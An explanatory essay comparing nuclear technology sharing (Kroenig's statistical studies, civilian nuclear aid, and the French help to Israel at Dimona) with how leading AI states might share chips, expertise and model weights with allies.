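# When and why leading AI states share frontier capabilities with allies

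## What states share when they share a dangerous technology

States that lead in a dangerous technology usually keep it from others but occasionally share it. From 1959 to 1965, France helped Israel work towards a nuclear bomb. The United States refused Israeli requests for the same help and tried to stop the French from providing it, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of research on such transfers.

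A state that shares a dangerous technology (the supplier) risks that the state receiving it (the recipient) will later quarrel with it or pass the technology to a third party, which is known as onward transfer. In *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2010) observed that scholars had studied at length why states want nuclear weapons but had hardly studied why other states supply them. He argues that suppliers act more on strategy than on money. They tend to help when they lack power projection over the recipient, meaning the ability to fight a conventional war on its territory, and when a third state is a common enemy of both. The question of why states share dangerous technology has now come up again with artificial intelligence, where the United States and China lead and other governments want what they have.

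A state can let an ally use a capability while keeping the capability itself, or it can hand it over permanently. Its reasons for doing the first may not be reasons for doing the second, so any explanation of why states share depends on what counts as sharing.

### Nuclear help and its near relations

Sensitive nuclear assistance is state-sanctioned help that directly advances a bomb programme. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counts three forms of it. The supplier can help design and build the weapon, provide a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, or help build the plants that make such material. An enrichment plant concentrates the isotope uranium-235, and a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. International inspectors assume that 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a basic bomb, and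 some experts think a beginner could build one with less. A plant that can produce such amounts repeatedly therefore helps the recipient more than a single shipment does.

Kroenig's list of cases up to 2000 has twelve recipients and six suppliers. Nine states acquired the bomb in that period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received this kind of help. But according to *Exporting the Bomb*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar on the same research, nearly every nuclear-armed state had substantial outside assistance. The two accounts probably differ mainly because Kroenig's definition is narrow. It excludes scientific exchanges, uranium mining, research and power reactors, the aircraft and missiles that carry a bomb, and any help to states that already have nuclear weapons. It therefore leaves out Britain's Trident missiles, both because they carry the bomb and because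 Britain was already a nuclear power when it got them. The missiles are American in design and go back to the United States for maintenance. Clapp (2026), in *Nuclear deterrence in Europe and the French 'forward deterrence' initiative*, thinks this dependence leaves Britain's force open to American influence.

Civilian nuclear aid is a separate and far more common practice. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. The United States must conclude a framework agreement under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act before it can export reactors, their critical parts or their fuel (Kerr and Nikitin, 2024, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, the partner needs a further arrangement to enrich or reprocess the American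 material. American law therefore draws the line in about the same place as Kroenig does.

The boundary between civilian and weapons-related nuclear help is, as Kroenig concedes, "often fuzzy in practice". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* points out that most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and a plant that makes reactor fuel is the same kind of plant as one that makes bomb material. Researchers also disagree about how harmless civilian help is. In Kroenig's tests, states that received help building reactors seemed, if anything, less likely to end up with a bomb, whereas Fuhrmann starts from a finding that recipients of nuclear aid are more likely to seek and acquire one. Drawing the line at enrichment and reprocessing is reasonable, but it is a convention.

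An ally that is promised protection receives no technology, only whatever caution the promise instils in its enemies. Stationing weapons on the ally's soil goes further. The United States keeps an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, and the hosts' own aircraft could carry some of them in a war. Yet the bombs have locks against unauthorised use, only the American president can release them, and the United States, in NATO's words, "maintains absolute control and custody" of them. It can also withdraw them, as it did from its storage sites in Greece and one of those in Türkiye. Clapp notes that Germany, which hosts bombs but has none of its own, could be left with less protection if the Americans pulled back. France is offering its neighbours less. The "forward deterrence" that President Macron announced in March 2026 includes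 consultations, joint exercises and perhaps the temporary stationing of French nuclear-capable aircraft on allied bases, but France keeps every decision to itself and gives no formal guarantee.

An ally under any of these arrangements still needs its protector, while a state with its own nuclear arsenal needs one much less and is therefore harder to influence. Kroenig lists this loss of influence among the reasons powerful states dislike the spread of nuclear weapons.

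### Chips, expertise and models

AI chips are one of the three main things a leading AI state can share. Companies use these advanced processors to train and run frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A recipient with enough chips can run large models at home and perhaps train its own. Once the chips are installed in the recipient's facilities, the supplier's remaining leverage comes mostly from its control over future deliveries, repairs and software.

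Expertise covers how to train a model, how to keep thousands of chips working together, and how to test the result for danger. Some of this fits in a manual, but the rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Uranium enrichment also depends on tacit knowledge. Centrifuge rotors spin at about 300 metres a second, and beginners struggle to keep them from crashing. Iraq tried a series of enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and failed with several. In AI, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that outside testers who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Even if a supplier stops teaching, it cannot take back the expertise others have already gained.

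A state can share an AI model without handing it over. A trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and the necessary chips can run and alter the model without its maker. The recipient's level of access to the file therefore matters when a state shares a model.

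Hosted access keeps a model furthest from the allies who use it. The model stays on its maker's computers, and users send it requests through an app or their own software. Some makers also let customers adapt a model without giving them the weights. The supplier can end all of this access at any moment, and users keep only the answers and code they have already received. In June 2026 a US order against foreign access led Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to switch off two new models for every customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded from this that allies can lose a frontier model overnight.

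A government can also ask to test a model before its public release. Charnock and colleagues sort such early access by depth. With black-box access, testers ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access lets them see some of what goes on inside the model, and white-box access lets them see everything and retrain it. Most outsiders get black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer can close a tester's account or set it to expire, but it cannot take back what the tester has learned, which may be a lot. Some grey-box data, for example, let a skilled tester work out a model's size and architecture. An ally's testers may also get a version that refuses nothing, which paying customers never get, and a dishonest tester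 could use it to plan a cyberattack.

A supplier can go further and place the weights on secure servers in the ally's country. This arrangement most resembles the American bombs at European bases, because the weights sit on allied soil but remain under the supplier's control. The supplier might protect them with a secure enclave, a sealed part of the hardware that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read it. Charnock and colleagues discuss enclaves as a way to let testers study a model without exposing its secrets, and think that such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. The supplier could withhold keys and updates, call its staff home and demand that the ally delete the file. But a file, unlike a bomb, can be copied, so the supplier would have trouble proving that no copy remained. Each new site also gives thieves another target. The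 *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

The most open form of sharing is to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The maker cannot then withdraw it. Websites can delete their copies, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep theirs, can remove the safeguards, and can ignore any later fixes. The maker usually keeps the means of producing the next model, because most open-weight releases omit the training code and data. Publication is also a poor way to favour an ally, since rivals and criminals can download the same weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of such models a matter of shared international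 interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

### Whose technology it is

In December 2026, the United States leads China in AI by some months. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The commentator scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Kimi K3, an open-weight model the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July, took third place on one well-known index behind two American models. The gap varies by skill. In *Open-weight models*,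 Epoch AI put the lag for open-weight models at six to seven months in hacking and other cyber tasks.

Gaps of this size affect how much an ally gains from American sharing. If an ally could download something nearly as good from a Chinese company half a year later, an American supplier's refusal would delay the ally by about half a year.

Companies rather than governments own most of this technology in both countries. The leading models belong to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. France could decide to help Israel because the French state controlled the knowledge and the plants. An AI state mostly influences sharing by permitting, promoting or forbidding what its companies do. Its main tool for forbidding transfers is export control, a law that requires a government licence to supply goods, software or knowledge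 to foreigners. The June order was an export control. Officials can promote a transfer by brokering a sale or helping to pay for it.

Permission is the hardest of the three to interpret. When a company publishes its model weights and its government does nothing, officials may approve, not care, or not have noticed. A transfer counts as sensitive nuclear assistance only if the state sanctioned it. A fair equivalent test for AI would be whether the government knew about the transfer and could have stopped it. By that standard, much AI sharing is state policy only in a weak sense.

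### Why researchers turn to nuclear history

Many researchers look to the history and strategy of nuclear weapons for guidance on AI, even though AI is software, built by private firms and used mostly for peaceful purposes. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for studies that draw on nuclear history or strategy to advise on AI, and found 43. They cluster around four problems: how societies first handle a transformative technology, how rival powers compete and deter one another, what international institutions and treaties could do, and how a country should regulate safety at home.

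These works give similar reasons for comparing AI with nuclear technology. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, both serve peaceful and military ends, and governments see both as sources of power. The argument often rests on the scale of the possible harm, which according to some of the works has no closer precedent. Several also compare AI chips with uranium and plutonium, because governments can track and withhold physical ingredients more easily than ideas.

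Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, and describes three uses. First, the comparison provides vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, reworked the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Second, it offers warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in the American lead, and a plan for AI that looked equally one-sided might well fail too. Third, it makes bold proposals for AI harder to dismiss, since statesmen once seriously discussed giving up the bomb to an international body.

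This argument is persuasive up to a point. But all 43 works had already chosen the nuclear comparison, so their number is better evidence of its popularity than of how well it performs. Hatz's argument also applies better to borrowing words and warnings than to making predictions. Predicting that Washington will treat AI as Paris treated the bomb in 1959 does require the two situations to be alike in the respects that influenced Paris's decision.

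None of the four clusters is about why a state would strengthen an ally by giving it a dangerous capability. The closest work in the review is Ding's study of American help with nuclear safety and O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which proposes sharing the benefits of AI widely while withholding essential inputs from states that don't join. This neglect is a little surprising because the nuclear record on sharing is unusually full. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that their study of early attempts at international control had only one case to learn from, whereas research on nuclear sharing can draw on Kroenig's six suppliers and twelve recipients, as well as on refusals, such as those Egypt received from Moscow and then Beijing.

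## What the statistics say about who gave nuclear help

Kroenig explains nuclear sharing by arguing that strong states lose more than weak ones when another state gets the bomb. Strength here means the ability to project power over a particular country, so it varies with the country in question. The United States can project power over almost every country without nuclear weapons, whereas a regional power may be able to do so only over its neighbours.

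### Why strong states have more to lose

In a 2010 talk, Kroenig listed five ways a new nuclear state harms a strong one. Invading the new nuclear state becomes far more dangerous. Threats to invade become less believable, so the strong state loses bargaining power. If the new arsenal sets off a regional crisis, the strong state may get drawn in because it has the means to take part. It has to divert diplomats, soldiers and spies to the problem. And it loses some of the influence it gets from offering protection.

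A weak state suffers hardly any of these losses. It couldn't have invaded the new nuclear state anyway, its threats had little effect before, and nobody relied on it for protection. It may even gain if the new arsenal constrains a strong rival.

The list omits the most obvious danger, which is that the recipient might one day use the bomb against its supplier. Weak and strong suppliers both face that danger, so it can't explain why one state helps and another refuses, though it may well explain why nearly all states refuse nearly all the time.

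Kroenig derives three conditions from this reasoning. First, a state that could invade the recipient should be less likely to help it, because helping would limit the supplier's own freedom to act. Second, a state should be more likely to help when it and the recipient have a common enemy, because the new arsenal would limit that enemy. Third, a state that depends on a superpower should be less likely to help anyone. A superpower can send forces almost anywhere, so it loses some freedom to act with every new nuclear state. It therefore refuses to help and tries to stop other suppliers, and its pressure works best on states that need its protection.

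The common-enemy condition is a little looser than the theory behind it, because it includes enemies too weak or too distant to invade the recipient. If the bomb mainly hurts states that could otherwise invade its owner, those enemies would lose little when the recipient gets nuclear help.

A simpler theory is that states object much more to their enemies having the bomb than to their friends having it. Kroenig compared this theory with his own in a later article on the great powers. The two differ most clearly over friends that a strong state could invade. The friendship theory implies that the United States should have been relaxed about an Israeli bomb, but the United States tried to prevent one, as Kroenig's theory would predict.

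The theory also implies that a supplier will share less as its military reach grows. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) quotes Kroenig's suggestion that China was exporting less sensitive nuclear technology because its growing reach gave it more to lose from distant nuclear states. Leon Sigal, reviewing Kroenig's book in *Pacific Affairs*, also notes that China became more restrained as its reach expanded. This fits the theory, but China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, and its treaty obligations could explain some of the change.

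### Six suppliers and fourteen pairs

Kroenig's 2009 article on suppliers tested the three conditions on data from 1951 to 2000. According to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, he counted states as possible suppliers if they had nuclear weapons or had mastered parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment. Every state without nuclear weapons was a possible recipient. He looked at whether the possible supplier gave the possible recipient sensitive nuclear assistance in each dyad-year, meaning one pair of states in one year. France and Israel in 1959 and France and Israel in 1960 are therefore two dyad-years.

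His data include few cases of help. This table groups them by supplier, using the list in Kroenig's companion article on recipients. The years show when each recipient first got such help from any supplier.

| Supplier | Recipients | Recipients with a bomb by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) | Israel, Pakistan |
| China | Pakistan (1974), Iran (1984), Algeria (1986) | Pakistan |
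| Pakistan | Iran (1984), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) | None |
| Soviet Union | China (1958) | China |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) | None |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) | None |

France, China and Pakistan are the suppliers in eleven of the fourteen pairs, so any general statement about what suppliers do mostly describes those three governments.

Researchers usually analyse yes-or-no outcomes like these with logistic regression, which estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the odds of a "yes". When "yes" is very rare, the method tends to underestimate how likely it is. Kroenig drew on the work of Gary King and Langche Zeng, who had devised a correction for this.

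All three relationships were in the direction Kroenig had predicted. Suppliers were less likely to help states they could invade, more likely to help states with which they shared an enemy, and less likely to help anyone if they were themselves vulnerable to superpower pressure. Good Authority adds that members of the NPT were less likely to provide help. Kroenig concluded that the supplier's strategic position mattered most and that explanations based on economic motives "do not find support in the data".

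Some of the fourteen pairs fit the pattern badly. West Germany and Italy both depended on the United States for their defence, which should have held them back, yet West Germany helped Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing, and Italy helped Iraq with reprocessing. West Germany and Brazil also had no obvious enemy that both seriously feared. The Soviet Union helped China even though it could have invaded it. According to Sigal, Kroenig's explanation is that Moscow wanted to strengthen an alliance against the United States and gave its help grudgingly.

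Money is the obvious explanation for a sale like West Germany's. IGERT describes Kroenig's position more mildly than the 2009 abstract does. In its account, economic considerations have a small influence, and states sometimes help for profit, but not when it would undermine their own security. On this reading, a state's strategic position determines whether it can sell safely, and the prospect of a large contract may then determine whether it does.

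The economic result is also less informative than it looks, because with so few transfers, a real but moderate effect of money could easily go undetected. In a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) argues that comparing national incomes may also miss the motive, because a sum that is trivial to a state can be very tempting to the officials and scientists who arrange the deal.

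### How likely any one transfer was

A rough calculation shows how rare these transfers were. Suppose that in an average year between 1951 and 2000, ten states could have supplied sensitive help and a hundred could have received it. That makes 1,000 possible pairs a year, or 50,000 dyad-years over the whole period. Fourteen pairs started sharing in that time, so the chance that an average pair would start in a given year was 0.028%, or about one in 3,600.

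Now take a pair with a common enemy and a supplier that couldn't invade the recipient. Suppose that each of these two conditions multiplies the odds of help by five. (Five is an illustrative figure and not one of Kroenig's estimates.) Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds becomes adding:

- The average pair's odds of 0.00028 have a logarithm of about −8.18.
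- Multiplying by five adds 1.61, and doing it twice adds 3.22, which gives −4.96.
- Converting back gives odds of about 0.007, or a yearly chance of 0.7%.

The favoured pair is twenty-five times as likely to start sharing as the average pair, but its chance of doing so in any given year is still less than 1%. Over ten years, if nothing changes, the chance of a transfer is about 7%. If each condition multiplied the odds by ten, the yearly chance would still be below 3%.

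The starting figure assumes that ten states could realistically have been suppliers, which is a guess. With twenty, all the probabilities would be about half as large. Counting every year of continuing help, and not just the first, would raise them, but they would then measure the chance that help is under way rather than the chance that it begins. It would also treat seven years of French help to Israel as seven independent decisions, which they were not.

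So the three conditions help rank pairs by how likely they are to share, but they don't reliably predict which pair will share next year. A government worried about a transfer would learn more from watching the few highest-ranked pairs closely than from the yearly probabilities.

### Whether the help produced bombs

Kroenig's companion article, *Importing the Bomb*, looks at the recipients and gives four reasons why help should matter. A recipient with a proven design can skip years of design work. It learns from people who have already made the mistakes. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully working. It saves money, and suppliers with a strategic interest have often charged little or nothing. And it may finish before other governments notice and apply pressure.

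To test this, Kroenig followed 156 countries between 1945 and 2000, a total of 5,901 country-years. He used a hazard model, which estimated the risk that a country without the bomb would get it in a given year. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade, the risk was about eight times as high (an increase of 711%) for countries that had received sensitive help as for those that had not. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the risk was a little over four times as high for those that had received such help.

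The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The standard error behind the eightfold figure implies a 95% range from about 2 to 28 times. For the countries with weapons programmes, the range is from just over 1 to about 17 times.

Industrial capacity mattered more than nuclear help. Countries with domestic steelmaking and a large electricity supply had about thirty times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons as countries without them. Kroenig takes the two results together as evidence that a country's ability to build the bomb explains proliferation better than its desire for one.

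Even at eight times the risk of other countries, a country that received nuclear help was unlikely to get the bomb in any given year. The twelve recipients add up to 197 country-years, counting each from its first help until it got the bomb, or until 2000 if it didn't. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, got the bomb in that time, which comes to about 1.5% a year. Among the other countries, at most six got the bomb in some 5,700 country-years, or about 0.1% a year. The other nine recipients had no bomb when the study period ended, although North Korea tested one in 2006.

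The finding also depends heavily on those three successes. It remained statistically significant when Kroenig removed any one of China, Israel and Pakistan from the data, but not when he removed any two. He says this is unsurprising, since only one case of a recipient getting the bomb would then remain. He is right, but this also shows how little evidence there is.

A harder problem is that suppliers chose whom to help. The enemy that makes a supplier willing to share often also makes the recipient want the bomb badly, so some recipients might have been determined enough to succeed without help. Kroenig tried to account for this by matching recipients with non-recipients that were similar in wealth, rivalries and other measured traits. The estimated effect grew to more than thirteen times the risk, on a sample of 280 country-years. But matching can only balance traits that researchers have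 measured, and a yes-or-no variable for having a long-standing rival is a crude measure of how frightened a government was. The comparison among the 18 countries with weapons programmes accounts for determination more directly, and the effect there was smaller.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that help is worth as much as Kroenig thinks. According to Kroenig's summary of Montgomery's 2005 article, states that receive equipment and designs will still struggle if they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience of running a weapons programme. Montgomery has since argued that help can even hold a programme back. One possible reason is that a government that buys a plant may put off training people who could build, repair and improve one, and then be stuck when the supplier leaves or the imported design doesn't suit local industry.

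Kroenig's and Montgomery's positions are closer than they seem. Kroenig's argument relies on tacit knowledge, and his best examples are suppliers who sent people as well as parts. Montgomery's argument applies best to recipients that got equipment and were then left alone. Kroenig's main variable can't separate these situations because it records only whether a country has ever received sensitive help. His list includes Egypt because France helped it with reprocessing from 1980, yet in the same article he describes it as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away. He codes Egypt the same as Israel, to which France gave a reprocessing plant and a weapon design.

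### Civilian help

Fuhrmann argues from his large collection of civilian nuclear agreements that states give civilian help to strengthen their allies, to improve relations with the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. Both he and Kroenig point to common enemies, although they studied different kinds of help. This is probably the best support for Kroenig's second condition, since Fuhrmann's evidence doesn't depend on fourteen pairs.

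The two accounts differ on the first condition. The United States was one of the main suppliers of civilian nuclear technology while it refused to share sensitive nuclear technology. The political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller explain the superpowers' generosity by competition between hierarchies, each consisting of a leading state and the followers that accept its lead in exchange for benefits. When a rival hierarchy also offers benefits, each leader has to give more to keep its followers, and nuclear technology was one benefit Washington and Moscow could offer.

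Colgan and Miller's explanation is compatible with Kroenig's as long as strong states can share something valuable that falls short of a bomb. A strong state loses little and gains some loyalty when an ally gets a research reactor under inspection, but it would lose a good deal if the ally got a reprocessing plant. Competition between hierarchies would then explain why strong states share nuclear technology, and Kroenig's theory would explain which technology they withhold.

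Whether they can stop there depends on what civilian help leads to. Fuhrmann argues in his doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that it builds up a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of trained scientists, which make a government more willing to start a weapons programme. His statistics supported this and also linked civilian help to actually getting the bomb. Kroenig suggested that the NPT might explain his contrary result for reactors, since countries may give up the option of a bomb in exchange for peaceful technology. The studies also used different measures. Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever had foreign help in building a reactor, so one small research reactor counted the same as a dozen power stations.

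Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. He accepts that nuclear energy programmes make a state more capable of building weapons, but argues that they also have political effects that make proliferation less likely. For example, other governments are more likely to detect a secret weapons programme that runs beside a civilian one. If Miller is right, civilian help can increase a country's ability to build the bomb without much changing the number of bombs.

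Competition between suppliers can also weaken the barrier between civilian and sensitive help, because a supplier that adds an enrichment plant to its offer may win a reactor contract from one that won't. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union blocked this route to the bomb by thwarting such competition, and that the conditions that let them do so may be eroding. The superpowers play a larger part in Gheorghe's account than in Kroenig's third condition, because they policed the whole market and not only the states that depended on them.

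### Which cases count

With only fourteen positive pairs, a single decision about what to include can affect the results. The most disputed omission is American cooperation with Britain. Sigal reports that Kroenig leaves out American help to Britain and France after the Second World War for the same reason he leaves out the Trident missiles. That reason doesn't apply to the war itself, when British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Wellerstein points out that the United States essentially accepted that this work would lead to a British bomb.

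The wartime cooperation also took place before the study period starts in 1951. But a theory about why states share the bomb ought to cover the first time it happened. If included, the British case would be a fifteenth pair. It would support the common-enemy condition, since both countries were fighting Germany, and count against the idea that strong states don't share.

Some transfers may also be missing from the data because they stayed secret. Kroenig included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it. He argues that secret transfers generally become known within a few years, and that his study period ended long enough before he wrote for this to have happened. That is reasonable for large plants, which are hard to hide, but less convincing for a weapon design, which fits in a bag. Kroenig himself notes that many people suspect Pakistan of having given designs to Iran and North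 Korea, though there is no firm evidence that it did.

Each state also appears in the data as a single actor with one set of interests. Wellerstein finds this unconvincing for Pakistan, where the engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology abroad. He asks whose strategy should count when a government is so divided. At a Wilson Center event, Kroenig answered that Khan acted with the consent and support of the Pakistani government and that senior officials had a strategic purpose. Even if he is right, those officials and Khan could have had different motives. For example, a general may have wanted to trouble the United States while Khan wanted money.

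Some suppliers of nuclear help are not states. Carnegie (2010) invited Kroenig and David Albright, who wrote *Peddling Peril*, to discuss how nuclear technology spreads, and listed companies and illicit networks alongside states as sources of help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear work, also runs technical cooperation programmes. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) introduced a study by Brown and Kaplow of whether these programmes affect the spread of weapons. A country recorded in Kroenig's data as having received no help may have had plenty from sources like these.

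### What "probabilistic" can mean with fourteen cases

Kroenig describes his theory as probabilistic, meaning that the three conditions make help more or less likely but don't determine it. West Germany's help to Brazil therefore doesn't refute the theory. Wellerstein objects that it is hard to see what this means for real events. He has a point, because if no single exception can refute a theory, there must be some other way to test it.

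Researchers usually interpret a probability as describing a large group of cases. If a model assigns a 1% chance of help to each of a thousand dyad-years (one pair of states in one year), about ten should contain help, and a count of zero or fifty would be evidence against the model. The tens of thousands of dyad-years without help in Kroenig's data are evidence too, because the theory is supported if strong states had many opportunities to share and almost never did.

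Most of the empty dyad-years, however, involved no request, since few governments without nuclear weapons ever asked anyone for a reprocessing plant. Because every non-nuclear state counts as a possible recipient, a country that never asked looks the same in the data as one that asked and got nothing. The theory is about how suppliers respond to states that want help, so a sharper test would examine only the requests and which of them suppliers granted. Each row would then record a supplier's decision, though there would be far fewer rows and researchers would have to find the refusals in the archives.

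Other research on nuclear weapons has run into the same shortage of cases. In a separate study, Kroenig found that states with larger nuclear arsenals tend to win nuclear crises. Higgins et al. reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that winning was associated with having an arsenal able to survive a first strike, not a larger one. They also warned that nuclear crises are so rare and uncertain that any conclusion from them is shaky, including their own. Their reanalysis shows how easily a finding from a small dataset can change when other researchers make different choices, though it doesn't show that the results on nuclear help are wrong.

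Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser (2014) argued in *The Case for Using Statistics to Study Nuclear Security* that statistical work belongs in the study of nuclear security, and the historian Francis Gavin replied that June in *What We Do, and Why it Matters* (2014). Statistics are worth keeping, at least for nuclear help, because a researcher who uses them has to count the pairs of states that didn't share. A historian who studied only France and Israel could explain that case well and never notice how many other states with common enemies kept their technology to themselves.

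The statistics can't show what officials were thinking, which is largely what Kroenig's theory is about. Sigal concludes that the argument ultimately rests on the historical examples. These vary widely in quality. Wellerstein judges that the theory works exceptionally well for France and Israel, where open archives show who made the decisions and why, but that nobody can yet be sure about Pakistan.

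## France helps Israel

French nuclear help to Israel began with scientists, several years before politicians got involved. The physicist Francis Perrin, who soon became France's high commissioner for atomic energy, visited Israel's Weizmann Institute in 1949. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Israel's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997), the French research centre at Saclay then invited Israeli scientists. Around 1953 the chemist Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired Israel's atomic energy commission, offered to sell the French a method for extracting uranium from low-grade ores. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior official at the French Atomic Energy Commission, told the historian Avner Cohen that Bergmann asked for 100 million old francs and settled for 60 million (*Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt by Avner Cohen*, 1993). The French received five or six volumes of instructions, and in 1955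 the Americans published the same method.

David Ben-Gurion, who returned as Israel's prime minister in 1955, asked Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, to find out whether the country could build the means to make a bomb. Bergmann favoured self-reliance, but Peres wanted a foreign supplier for as much of the project as possible. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015), by Cohen and William Burr, recounts that Israel also asked the United States in July 1956 for help with a reactor and for ten tons of heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Washington insisted on strict inspection because the reactor could make plutonium, and Israel dropped the request.

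### Suez

That same month Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. France was already in dispute with him because Egypt was supporting the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria. In mid-September Peres and Bergmann met the heads of the French commission and asked for help towards some kind of nuclear capacity. Goldschmidt remembered them adding that once the Americans saw Israel becoming independent in this field, they would probably offer the security guarantee they had so far refused. The French agreed in principle to sell a small research reactor.

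Five weeks later, French, British and Israeli leaders met secretly at Sèvres to plan an attack on Egypt. Cohen and Burr write that the reactor sale won top-level political approval there. The Jerusalem Post's *The French connection and Israel's alleged nuclear prowess* casts doubt on whether France and Israel made even an informal deal. The attack began on 29 October and became a political disaster within weeks. The Soviet premier threatened rocket attacks on Paris, London and Tel Aviv, the United States put pressure on its allies, and the invaders had to withdraw.

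Sigal regards Suez as the crisis that exposed how far France's power projection had declined. French troops reached Egypt, but France couldn't keep them there against the wishes of both superpowers. A measure of military reach that counted only soldiers and ships would miss that limit. France still faced a hostile Egypt and could no longer rely on invading it.

Guy Mollet, the prime minister, had told parliament in January 1956 that France would renounce nuclear weapons, but by June he had softened enough to allow studies of a bomb. According to Goldschmidt, Mollet was determined to have one after Suez, and the reason was "surely the humiliation". The Israeli project grew at the same time. During 1957 the small research reactor became a large plutonium-producing one, on roughly the same scale as France's G-1 reactor at Marcoule. France and Israel also added a plant to extract the plutonium.

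### The Dimona agreements

Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, Mollet's successor as prime minister, gave Peres his final approval as he was losing office. He agreed orally on the night his government fell. The Times of Israel's *France's government was collapsing, but Peres would not take 'non'* reports that he signed a paper the next morning, when he no longer had authority, and that it carried the previous day's date. The Center for Israel Education dates the letter 30 September 1957 and the signature 1 October. Cohen and Burr put the signing of the agreement itself later in October, though they give two different days. Oneindia's *New book shows peacemaker Peres's nuclear role* (2007) reports that Michael Bar-Zohar's biography of Peres also describes a secret 1957 pact in which the two countries promised to cooperate in researching and producing nuclear weapons.

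Work started in 1958 at a desert site near Dimona. France supplied the reactor, uranium, engineers and training. The plutonium reprocessing plant made this sensitive nuclear assistance in Kroenig's sense. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the plant came under a separate contract between Israel and the French company Saint-Gobain. The French state still approved it. Goldschmidt recalled that Perrin, who had been happy to help Israel start in atomic energy, hesitated over the plant for days or weeks. Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the commission with him, finally demanded a yes or a no, and Perrin signed.

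The evidence that France gave Israel a weapon design is weaker. Kroenig says it did, but Goldschmidt said he didn't know how Israel had obtained a design without carrying out a test. He also pointed out that in 1956 the French didn't know how to make a bomb themselves. (They first tested one in February 1960.) Goldschmidt handled the commission's foreign relations, but the project was so secret that his not knowing is only weak evidence that France didn't share a design.

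Other countries also supplied Israel. In 1959 Norway sold it 20 tons of heavy water on a promise of peaceful use, and the shipment went directly from Britain. Some British officials wanted to tell Washington, but the government did not.

### Why France did it

Wellerstein is confident about this case because archives are open, but most of the open files are American. The National Security Archive's *Before Dimona* states that its editors had no access to documents on French–Israeli nuclear relations. Much of what is known about the French side comes from officials who spoke more than thirty years later, and they don't always agree.

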